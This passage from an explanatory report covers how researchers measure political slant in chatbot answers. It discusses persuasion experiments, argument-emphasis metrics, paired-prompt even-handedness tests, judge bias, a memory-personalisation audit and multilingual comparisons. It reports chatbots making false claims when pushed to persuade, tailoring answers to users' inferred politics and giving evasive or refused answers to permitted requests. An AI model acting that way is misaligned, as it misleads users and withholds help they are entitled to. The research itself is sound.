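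Facebook deliberately showed flagged links to fewer people, so fact-checking may partly explain why their total effect was so small. The ratio of 46 therefore doesn't show that fact-checking failed. The larger estimate also involves more guesswork. The researchers predicted the effects of most of the links without testing them, and adding up effects view by view assumes that a person's tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. They also measured intentions to get vaccinated, not actual vaccinations, and their suggestion that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated comes from an exploratory analysis. But the data left out videos, photos and text-only posts, so the total effect of vaccine content on Facebook could have been larger.

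The *Tribune* story shows how emphasis can mislead even when the facts are right. The article said the cause of the doctor's death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline on Facebook probably never opened it. Facebook's fact-checkers could flag links as out of context as well as false, but they did not flag this one. A chatbot that opens with an alarming study and puts the caveat in its sixth paragraph could mislead hurried readers in a similar way.

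The same kind of estimate would be much harder to produce for chatbots. Facebook could count how many people saw one headline, but chatbot conversations are mostly private and their wording varies, so only the companies have the records to estimate how many people received a particular slant. Allen, Watts and Rand could also treat a fall in willingness to get vaccinated as harm, because there was strong evidence that the vaccines saved lives. There is no comparable evidence for treating a change in opinion about rent caps as harm. A headline implying that a vaccine killed someone is also much more obvious than a slant spread through a balanced answer, so the study gives no direct evidence of how much such a slant would change anyone's opinion.

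### When slant and falsehood occur together

A chatbot that tries hard to persuade may also become less accurate. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 76,977 people in the UK, the treatment groups discussed a political issue with a chatbot that was told to change their minds and argued for only one side. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible.

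Instructing chatbots to use facts made them more persuasive, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training had a similar effect. When the researchers used a second model to choose the replies most likely to persuade, two openly available models, one small and one large, became 2.3 points more persuasive on average, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

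The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. In one test, a model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than a model told to use facts. This is weak evidence, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to have much effect either way. More convincingly, across all the conditions, the number of false claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

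In the most persuasive conversations, chatbots made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That leaves about 15.5 accurate claims per conversation, compared with about 4.7 in the average conversation. Rand, one of the study's senior authors, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) quotes him as saying that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A chatbot that stopped before it ran out of true claims could still persuade people without a fact-checker finding anything wrong.

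Counting errors could also misrepresent which side a chatbot favours. In related experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Politically balanced groups of laypeople confirmed the difference, which makes a biased fact-checking model a less likely explanation. Gordon Pennycook, who co-led the research, compares it to the finding that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate information. Whatever the cause, an auditor who measured slant by counting errors would flag the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates more often, even if all of them were equally slanted.

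Partisan websites that pass as local newspapers, known as "pink slime" sites, fall between slant and falsehood. Two NewsGuard analysts asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 of these sites had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes these results from the analysts' September 2026 article in *Politico* magazine.

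The rates ran from 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24 answers) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24). With so few questions per chatbot, many of the smaller gaps between the others could be chance. The analysts chose subjects that the sites had covered, so the rate for political questions in general is probably lower. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think this may be more because the progressive sites publish more often than because the chatbots are biased. The cause makes little difference to a reader if the answers adopted the sites' emphasis, but a citation alone doesn't show that they did, and most of the answers also cited other sources.

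When a chatbot draws on a partisan site disguised as a neutral one, every sentence in its answer could be true and the reader would still come away with a false belief about the source. Unlike with a slant, a researcher can establish this from a single answer by looking up who runs the site. The usual remedies for false information also work, since a company can label the site as partisan or stop its chatbot from using it. But a label only corrects the belief about the source, and the chatbot could still copy the site's choice of arguments.

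## Measuring slant in the text of answers

Many studies of chatbots' politics have used questionnaires written for people. The political compass test, for example, presents statements to agree or disagree with and turns the replies into a position on an economic and a social axis. This works for people who will state their opinions, but a chatbot that gives balanced answers would normally respond to "rent caps do more harm than good" with arguments on both sides, which the questionnaire can't record. To get a score, the tester has to forbid the balanced answers that users receive.

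Phan and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared models' policy preferences with those of US politicians. They told each model to choose between two policies by answering only A or B. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused when the choice was close, so they left it out of the results. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused, and they counted each refusal as an even split, which may have made it look more moderate.

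Questionnaire results also depend on wording. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues found that paraphrasing statements like those in the compass test can change models' replies a lot. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan report that Röttger's group recommended studying how political values appear in what models write, instead of asking models for their values.

Even a stable questionnaire score might be a poor guide to slant in a model's writing. Phan and colleagues found that Grok 4.3 came closest to the midpoint between the two parties, making it the most neutral by that measure. But when they compared how seven leading models wrote about matching left-wing and right-wing subjects, Grok 4.3 was the least consistent in tone and framing.

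### Five measures of emphasis

Argument salience is how much emphasis an answer gives to each argument it raises. To measure it, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan had a model judge check each answer against the debater's list of 243 arguments. For each argument on the answer's topic, the judge recorded whether the answer asserted it, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out.

Coverage is the share of the listed arguments that an answer asserts. If the list had five arguments on each side of rent caps, and an answer asserted four of the landlords' arguments and two of the tenants', its coverage would be 60% and would favour the landlords.

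Priority measures which arguments a model keeps when space is short. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked each question five times at each of four length limits (50, 100, 150 and 200 words). They called an argument "core" if a model asserted it in at least three of the five answers at every length, and "contextual" if it did so at only some lengths. A "marginal" argument appeared at least once but never in three of the five answers at any length, and an "absent" one never appeared. The four categories score 3, 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Between 13% and 22% of the arguments were core, depending on the model.

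Elaboration is the share of an answer's words that go on a particular argument. Some words serve several arguments at once, so the count for argument *a* is

S(a) = D(a) + Σ length(s) ÷ n(s)

where D(a) is the number of words that express only that argument. The sum covers each phrase *s* that the argument shares with others, and n(s) is the number of arguments sharing it. Take the sentence "Rent caps discourage new building and repairs". The first three words serve both arguments, so each gets 1.5 of them. The argument about building gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 words and the argument about repairs gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The word "and" counts for neither. Dividing by the length of the whole answer, W, gives the argument's share:

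λ(a) = S(a) ÷ W

Position is simply which side the first argument supports. The last measure, assertion asymmetry, is how much the split of words between the two sides changes when dismissed arguments no longer count. Suppose an answer of 200 words spends 90 on the landlords' arguments and 45 on the tenants', and 15 of those 45 go on a point that it raises only to dismiss. The remaining 65 words are introductions, hedges and other material. The landlords' share is

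90 ÷ (90 + 45) = 67% of what the answer raises
90 ÷ (90 + 30) = 75% of what it asserts.

An auditor who counted every word about tenants as a word in their favour would understate the slant by eight percentage points.

These measures don't capture how firmly an answer states each point. The word count leaves out hedges such as "might" and "some argue", and the judge counts an argument as asserted unless the answer disputes it. "Caps prevent displacement" and "some argue that caps might prevent displacement" would therefore both count as assertions, with similar word counts. An answer could pass as even if it stated its points about landlords flatly and hedged its points about tenants.

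### What eight models emphasised

The questions were neutral, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used the four short limits, a limit of 1,000 words and no limit at all. With five answers each time, that makes

28 topics × 6 lengths × 8 models × 5 answers = 6,720 answers.

Two of Google's models refused some questions about prostitution or sex selection, which left 6,645.

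Nineteen topics fell on a social axis from libertarian (personal freedom) to authoritarian (order, tradition and authority). Nine fell on an economic axis from left to right. Two topics were on both axes and two on neither. A model's tilt on an axis is a signed average of the emphasis it gives to arguments, with libertarian and left-wing arguments counted as positive. The list contains slightly more arguments on those sides (89 libertarian against 83 authoritarian, and 41 left-wing against 36 right-wing), so a model that gave every argument equal emphasis would have a small positive tilt. A model's tilt should be compared with that value rather than with zero.

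| Measure | Axis | Average tilt of the eight models | Lowest and highest | The list's own tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Social | +0.30 | +0.24 to +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Priority | Economic | +0.18 | +0.09 to +0.24 | +0.06 |
| Elaboration | Social | +0.23 | +0.15 to +0.32 | +0.04 |
| Elaboration | Economic | +0.31 | +0.16 to +0.44 | +0.06 |

Every model leaned libertarian and left by both measures. The coverage results were similar, except that Grok 4 fell slightly below the list's own tilt on the economic axis. Leaving out dismissed arguments made all eight models more libertarian, by 0.07 on average. It also moved models left on the economic axis by an average of 0.03, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 moved slightly right. Earlier studies that used the political compass test also placed models in the libertarian-left quadrant, so the two approaches agree on direction, even though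 questionnaires are a poor guide to individual models.

The economic result is the less reliable one because it rests on so few topics and Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan estimated the uncertainty only from repeated answers. Even by that estimate, Grok 4's economic tilt was within about one standard deviation of the list's tilt. All eight models lean the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same nine questions.

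The choice of topics also affects what the labels mean. The left-wing side of the economic axis includes subsidies for vocational training and space exploration, which many conservatives support. The libertarian side of the social axis includes legal cannabis and abolishing the death penalty, but also gun ownership and homeschooling, so a libertarian tilt on these topics is not a tilt towards either American party.

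The list is also not a neutral standard. It has six arguments for closing the Guantanamo Bay detention camp and three for keeping it open, so a model that gave each argument equal space would devote two thirds of that space to the case for closure. Subtracting the list's own tilt corrects for this imbalance across a whole axis, but not for good arguments that the debater left out. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan advise against treating the tilts as absolute measures of political bias.

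Some of the answers weren't balanced. Between 10% and 23% of the words, depending on the model, were in sentences that reached a verdict or made a recommendation. An answer that concludes in favour of abolition will naturally develop the case for abolition, and a reader can see which side it is on. The tilts therefore include both this open advocacy and the less visible kind. The four closed models in the study (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4) date from 2025 or earlier, so their successors may behave differently.

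All the measurements relied on one model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Two people independently repeated 200 of its decisions about whether an answer asserted, dismissed or omitted an argument. The judge agreed with them 93.5% and 93.0% of the time, and they agreed with each other 90.5% of the time. Both rates were lowest for dismissals, at around 80%. For the word counts, the same people marked the judge's labels right or wrong, approving 88% and 89% of sentences. That check is easier to pass, because people tend to accept a plausible label they are shown.

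High agreement shows that the judge made few errors, but those errors could still favour one side. For instance, the judge might recognise a loosely worded libertarian argument more readily than an authoritarian one. Still, agreement on which arguments appeared was above 90%, so such errors are unlikely to explain the larger tilts.

### Sending matching requests from both sides

Compiling a list of arguments takes expert work for each new topic. A paired-prompt test avoids this work by comparing the answer to one side's request with the answer to the other side's. Anthropic published one in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests include persuasive essays, funny stories and summaries of research. In one pair, one request is about Democratic healthcare policy and the other is about Republican healthcare policy.

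A model judge looks at each pair of answers and rates even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points, the pair scores low. The judge also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused. In the first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These scores are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the others with one.

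Even-handedness scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The even-handedness score rose because Mythos 5.1 treated requests for humorous stories that argue a political position, and requests to convince the user of one, more fairly.

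In October, Anthropic reported a score of 99% for even-handedness for its 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot then ran its own test, using 36 pairs of mirror-image requests and a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge rated Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. These results are consistent with a very high score, but 34 out of 36 is also consistent with a true rate from about 82% to 98%. The site found stronger signs of uneven treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

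A test can no longer distinguish between new models when they all score close to 100%. It may also be a poor measure of how they perform in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. In about 0.01% of US conversations, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for. They more often asked things like where candidates stood on an issue. Making political jokes fairer can raise a model's score without helping people who ask that sort of question.

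OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with varying political slants and intended to mirror real use. The test rates each answer separately on five kinds of bias. A test like this can include the neutral questions that produce balanced answers, but the judge has to spot a slant without a second answer for comparison.

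### Phan and colleagues' stricter test

Phan and colleagues also use pairs, but their judge looks for subtler differences, using a catalogue of 38 techniques in seven categories. The earlier section on balanced answers describes some of these techniques.

| Category | What it covers | How it might look in an answer on rent caps |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | Which facts and examples appear | Only studies in which construction fell |
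| Framing and emphasis | Space, order and labels | "Price controls" instead of "tenant protections" |
| Linguistic manipulation | Loaded or sceptical wording | Landlords "note", tenants "claim" |
| Agency and causality | Who gets credit or blame | "Evictions occurred" instead of "landlords evicted tenants" |
| Sourcing and authority | Whose views appear, and how they are described | "Respected economists" against "activists" |
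| Rhetorical deflection | Dismissing a point without answering it | Meeting complaints about rent with stories of tenants who sublet |
| Epistemic double standards | How much proof each side needs | Asking only the tenants' side for controlled studies |

The test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Each model gets five versions of a request to say that a subject is good, bad, right or wrong, which makes 1,000 pairs of answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered criticism of particular practices and movements instead. When asked the same about Christianity, it wrote a critique under ten headings.

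The judge gives two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it rates the rhetoric of both answers together as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. Phan and colleagues also used Anthropic's test on most of the models.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
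|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

A model can score 90% on Anthropic's test and about 40% for Sentiment Consistency. Anthropic's judge checks whether both sides got comparable help, whereas Phan and colleagues' judge marks a pair down for small differences in wording. When it published its test, Anthropic said that adding more criteria would make it harder for any model to pass, and that it had aimed for a compromise. A score on either test is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores on the same test. Even then, the set-up matters, since Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 on a test where Phan and colleagues got 90%.

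Newer models don't do reliably better. GPT-5 had a Sentiment Consistency of 42.6% and GPT-5.5 had 38.0%, and xAI's score fell by nearly half between Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3.

The wording of the request also makes a large difference. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% for Sentiment Consistency when the request began "Argue that" and 18.0% when it began "Tell me how". Röttger and colleagues found the same weakness in questionnaires. Using five wordings reduces the problem, but five others might well have given different averages.

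### Why caution can look like fairness

A model could do well on Sentiment Consistency by avoiding the question. Suppose one user asks for the case for rent caps and another asks for the case against, and the model tells both that the issue is complex and that thoughtful people disagree. The answers don't differ in rhetoric, so they lose no points for consistency. But both score badly for helpfulness, because neither makes the case the user asked for.

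Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, comes close to this pattern. It scored 48.6% for Sentiment Consistency, higher than any newer model in the table, and 24.4% for Helpfulness Consistency, lower than all of them. Phan and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's public system prompt, which asks for even-handedness. With the prompt, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed.

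The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is misleading, because the score is an average. If a helpful answer is worth 100 and an unhelpful one 0, a model that helps one side fully and refuses the other gets 50, and so does a model that gives both sides a half-helpful answer. The fall in Claude's score therefore shows that it became less helpful, but doesn't show whether it became less fair.

Phan and colleagues also describe the opposite shortcut, in which a model eagerly argues whatever it is asked to. They expect such a model to score high for helpfulness and low for Sentiment Consistency, because each answer is slanted. But two equally one-sided answers are consistent with each other, and the judge may rate them as consistent. On the "Argue that" requests, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for Sentiment Consistency.

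Every request in this test asks for one side, so an answer that cautiously gives both partly fails the task. But the developers intend the chatbot to give both sides when someone asks a neutral question. The test doesn't include neutral questions, so a low Helpfulness Consistency score doesn't count against balanced answers to them.

### Training a model to be more consistent

Phan and colleagues used the same ideas to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with about 1,000 prompts. Half were requests to say how good or bad something was, and the model earned a higher reward for more helpful answers. The other half were neutral requests of the form "Tell me about" a topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two reference answers to each neutral request, one with a covert left-wing spin and one with a covert right-wing spin. A judge then placed the model's answer on a five-point scale between them.

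For the neutral requests, the reward was the product of two numbers. An answer earned 4 points if it was midway between the two references, 2 if it was one step to either side and 1 if it was at either end. The training multiplied this by 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for one that sat on the fence and 0 for a broken one. So

midway and substantive: 4 × 3 = 12
slightly slanted and substantive: 2 × 3 = 6
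midway but on the fence: 4 × 1 = 4.

The reward thus strongly favored answers that were both balanced and informative. If the model couldn't achieve both, it got a higher reward for a slightly slanted answer than for an evasive one.

The trained model's Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than any of the leading models' scores. Its score on Anthropic's test also rose, from 82% to 98%. That test's prompts are quite different from the ones used in training, so the model did more than learn to pass one particular test. It is less certain that its answers to neutral questions became less slanted, because both tests mostly consist of requests that take a side.

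The weak point of this method is the midpoint between the left-wing and right-wing reference answers. If the right-wing answers were milder than the left-wing ones, the midpoint would lie to the left, and training would teach the model to lean left while appearing balanced. Phan and colleagues checked for this. In 97.6% of Gemini's pairs, the two answers differed clearly enough to use, and Gemini almost never slanted an answer the wrong way. GPT-5.5 would have been a worse choice, because only 44.6% of its pairs were usable. But the judge in this check was a language model, and no one compared the references with slanted answers written by people.

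### Pairs that aren't equivalent

A paired-prompt test assumes that a fair model would treat both halves of a pair alike, but that assumption is hard to accept for some of Phan and colleagues' pairs. One pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism. A model that praises individualism more readily than systemic racism has not necessarily shown a political slant. Another pairs the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Other pairs, such as empathy and logic or Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, have political associations in the United States but aren't opposing sides of any question.

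Mismatched pairs lower a fair model's score by an unknown amount, so a Sentiment Consistency of 40% doesn't mean a model is 60 points short of fairness. Comparing models on the same pairs is safer, but a model that described Piker and Fuentes accurately could still score below one that understated the difference between them.

Anthropic's pairs mostly take opposing positions on a single topic, which is a closer match, but one position can still have more evidence behind it than the other. If ten good studies support one side and two support the other, a model asked "what research backs up" each position can answer both accurately and still give one a thinner reply. Whether the judge counts that as bias would depend on the standard of neutrality it applies. A model may also be reacting to the politics that a request reveals about the user, which is a different problem from favouring one side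 whoever asks.

### Judges with leanings of their own

In Anthropic's test, Claude graded Claude's own answers, so Anthropic had other models grade a sample as a check. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness on 92% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on 94%. The models were more consistent than human graders, who agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude marked down. In some pairs, one answer said only that the issue was complex and opinions differed. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude's stricter reading of the same instructions is more useful for detecting covert slant. The gap between the two graders was largest for Llama 4, so some of that model's low score reflects Claude's strictness.

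Phan and colleagues rescored their models with three more judges. The trained Qwen model came first with all four judges, but the order of the others changed. GPT-5.5's Sentiment Consistency was 38.0% when GPT-5.5 was the judge and 26.8% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was, which moved it from third to last among the six leading models in this comparison. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means very little unless several judges agree on it.

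Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared bias either. They were trained on much of the same text and may all rate mildly left-wing wording as neutral. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's method is less exposed to this problem, because deciding whether an answer mentions a particular argument leaves less room for political judgement than deciding whether its tone is fair.

### Asking users from both parties

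Another way around the problem is to ask people to rate the answers, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did in *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluations* (2025). Using raters from both parties matters because people's own politics affect how they judge slant. If Republicans thought an answer on rent caps leaned left and Democrats thought it leaned right, the disagreement might reflect the raters' politics more than the answer. If both groups thought it leaned left, their politics would be a much weaker explanation. A model judge offers no comparable check, since nobody knows where its ratings place the political centre.

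Averaging ratings from many people also reduces random error, as averaging many answers does, but raters can't report slant they don't notice. Someone who has never heard the best argument for rent caps, for example, won't notice that an answer omits it, whichever party they support. Perceived slant is therefore better evidence about whether users trust a chatbot than about whether it influences them.

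### From text to opinion

Phan and colleagues write that models "covertly manipulate user opinion", but their scores measure the models' answers, not changes in readers' opinions. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan are more cautious and released their data so that others could study the effect on users. Of the features these studies measure, the amount of space given to each side's evidence has the best support from persuasion experiments.

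Which models appear most slanted also depends on the measure. On economic questions, GPT-4o had the largest tilt by elaboration and Qwen3.7-Plus had the largest by priority. GPT-4o would be the greater concern if readers respond mainly to how much they read about each side, while Qwen3.7-Plus would be if they remember only the few arguments that appear in every version of an answer. The text alone can't show which of these readers do.

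## Comparing answers by user, language and date, and tracing the cause

Most audits of chatbots' text send questions by script through the programming interface, which bypasses the app's instructions and the user's history. The answers can therefore differ from those in the app even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

The Decoder describes a five-week study of more than 24,000 AI answers to news questions in German-speaking countries. ChatGPT's API relied more on encyclopedias, niche sites and other non-journalistic sources than its website did, except when the researchers asked for a wide mix of sources. An auditor who used the API would have measured slant in answers based on pages that ordinary users were less likely to get.

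Opening a new account on the website solves only part of the problem, because a new account has no history. Suppose a chatbot slants its answers on rent caps left for left-wing users and right for right-wing users. The new account might get an answer in the middle, and the auditor would conclude that the chatbot was neutral, although most of its regular users were getting slanted answers.

*AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok adapted in this way to users' politics even when the users didn't state them. The users were language models posing as people with different political views, and they discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots. Invented personas may be more stereotyped than real people, so this doesn't show how much tailoring happens in ordinary accounts.

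### The Princeton audit of 160 accounts

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy ran a test on real ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections. Between 31 October and 3 November, it recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine). Participants told the researchers about their politics, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's account. Some were about candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs or local election news, and others were about whom to vote for.

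The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The judges received all four answers in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

Two answers to the same question differ somewhat even when the settings are identical, so the researchers subtracted that difference:

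memory effect = average gap between memory-on and memory-off answers − average gap between answers with the same setting

The result was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, counting movement in any direction (p < 0.001). Movement towards the participant's own party was 0.10 SD, which is statistically significant but less secure (p < 0.05). The effect of memory was largest for questions about the news.

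These numbers measure how far memory moved an answer, so they don't show that the personalised answers contain more partisan slant, which is how the Center describes them. An answer can move towards a user's party and become more balanced. In one published example, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0 for a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was drug costs. In another, the rating went from 0 to −3 for a Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy, and the personalised answer endorsed the Democratic candidate.

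Those two answers moved by 1.5 and 3 points, far more than the average. An average change of 0.1 points could come from small shifts in nearly every answer or large shifts in a few. The difference matters because a user could easily miss a shift of 0.1 points but would be unlikely to miss an endorsement.

The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both given with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and think the shift came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The Center for Information Technology Policy, however, found that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

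The audit compares each person's memory-on answers with their memory-off answers, so nobody had to decide what a neutral answer would look like. If both judges lean left, they should lean left on all four answers, and most of the error cancels. But any slant present in both settings cancels too, so the audit would miss it. The model can still see some personal details with memory off, so the audit may understate the full effect of personalisation.

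The researchers could detect the shift towards people's own parties only because they had asked participants about their politics. In an average over all users, shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change as they refine the method. It also covers only one chatbot over four days of an election campaign, when answers to political questions may draw on unusually partisan material.

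### Models that adapt to the auditor they infer

A script with no history can still give a model clues about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether such clues affect answers to the questionnaires that place most chatbots on the left. Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear. In April 2026, the researchers put questions from the political compass test and two Pew Research Center sources to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 30,990 answers. Some questions had no introduction, while others followed a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

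Pew's surveys record how Democrats and Republicans answered each question, so Törnberg and Schimmel could check which party's answers each model's were closer to. These are the results for the 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most:

| Stated identity of the person asking | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
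| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Across the six models, stating a conservative identity lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On a finer measure of distance between the models' answers and the parties' answers, stating a conservative identity had 8.0 times as much effect as stating a progressive one. The ratio is closer to three to one in the percentages above, and the models had less room to move left to begin with.

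Törnberg and Schimmel propose that models infer from a bare multiple-choice question that the asker is an academic, then give the answer they predict an academic wants. When they asked models to describe the likely asker, 94% of 353 replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time when the asker had no stated identity, 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. If this explanation is right, part of the left-wing lean that auditors measure comes from models adapting their answers to the auditors.

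One of Törnberg and Schimmel's own checks suggests that little of the lean comes from models trying to please academics. They told the models that the person asking was an ordinary American or a retiree answering a survey, or a student doing civics homework. The first two descriptions moved answers away from the Democrats' by about 0.03 on the finer measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. The student description made almost no difference. If models leaned left mainly to please academics, the lean should have shrunk much more when they were told someone else was asking. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under the usual test conditions, but say it can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

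The models may also have taken the sentence as an instruction, since "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be a request for a conservative view. Törnberg and Schimmel think this explains at most part of the change. They would expect a model with firm views to resist such an instruction, but the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved the most to the right (r = 0.80). However, this correlation rests on six models, and those that started further left had further to move.

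The models had to reply with a single letter, so the study doesn't show how balanced answers would change. In Princeton's audit, where people's chat histories supplied the clues and ChatGPT could answer at any length, the average shift was small. The two studies use different scales, but the contrast suggests that combining an explicit statement of identity with a forced choice exaggerates the shift most users would see. Auditors can repeat their questions under several stated identities and report how far the answers move, as Törnberg and Schimmel recommend.

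### The same topics in sixteen languages

In November 2026, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, compared what 11 models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests, such as a request for a news article about immigration. That made

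11 models × 16 languages × 14 topics = 2,464 combinations

and nearly 74,000 passages.

Software turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For every combination, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the ten passages in favour from the ten against, then applied it to the ten neutral ones. A score near +1 means a neutral passage reads like the case in favour, and one near −1 means it reads like the case against. They call the average of the ten scores the neutral point.

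The neutral point varied more between languages than between models on all 14 topics. Of the systematic differences between combinations of language, topic and model, 62% involved the language, 26% the topic alone and 12% the model. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language was consistently further towards one side. The 11 models also shared much of the pattern. The average of any ten predicted the remaining one with a mean correlation of 0.61, so a user who switched to another company's chatbot would still see much of the same pattern.

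The 62% is a share of a small quantity, however. Differences between passages in the same combination made up 88% of all the variation, and these passages differed in how the researchers had worded the request. As shares of the total,

language: 62% × 12% ≈ 7.4%
model: 12% × 12% ≈ 1.4%.

For any single answer, the wording of the question matters far more than the language or the model.

Translation could also explain some of the effect. Every model received the same translated phrases, so an oddly loaded Thai word could have shifted all 11 models together. Amayuelas and colleagues tested the effect of word choice by comparing near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. A synonym therefore had more than half as much effect as a new language,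 though a different translation would have to matter much more than a synonym to account for the whole language effect. The study didn't include a second, independent translation, which would help to settle this.

The neutral point also depends on the cases for and against a position. If a model wrote a timid case against immigration in Greek, the neutral point could shift even if its neutral passages were no different from the English ones. There is some reason for concern, because passages arguing against a position contained more hedging than passages in favour in every language. A model judge compared 12,318 pairs of these passages using Anthropic's even-handedness procedure and rated 14.5% as uneven. Uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance favoured the supporting case 11.5 times as often as the opposing one. Two other judges agreed on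 the topics and the direction, but the share of pairs rated as even ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across the three judges.

The study therefore shows only that a model's neutral writing falls in a different place relative to its own arguments in Greek than in English. It doesn't show whether a Greek reader gets a more left-wing account of immigration than an English reader, but the difference is reason enough not to assume that the results of an English audit hold in Greek.

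### Detecting a new hidden instruction

Comparing a chatbot's answers on two dates can reveal a change, and some changes are obvious. States United's *AI and Elections*, which tested how AI platforms answer voters' questions, reports that around 2 February 2026 Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for election queries than for others. A change in emphasis is harder to see because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next anyway.

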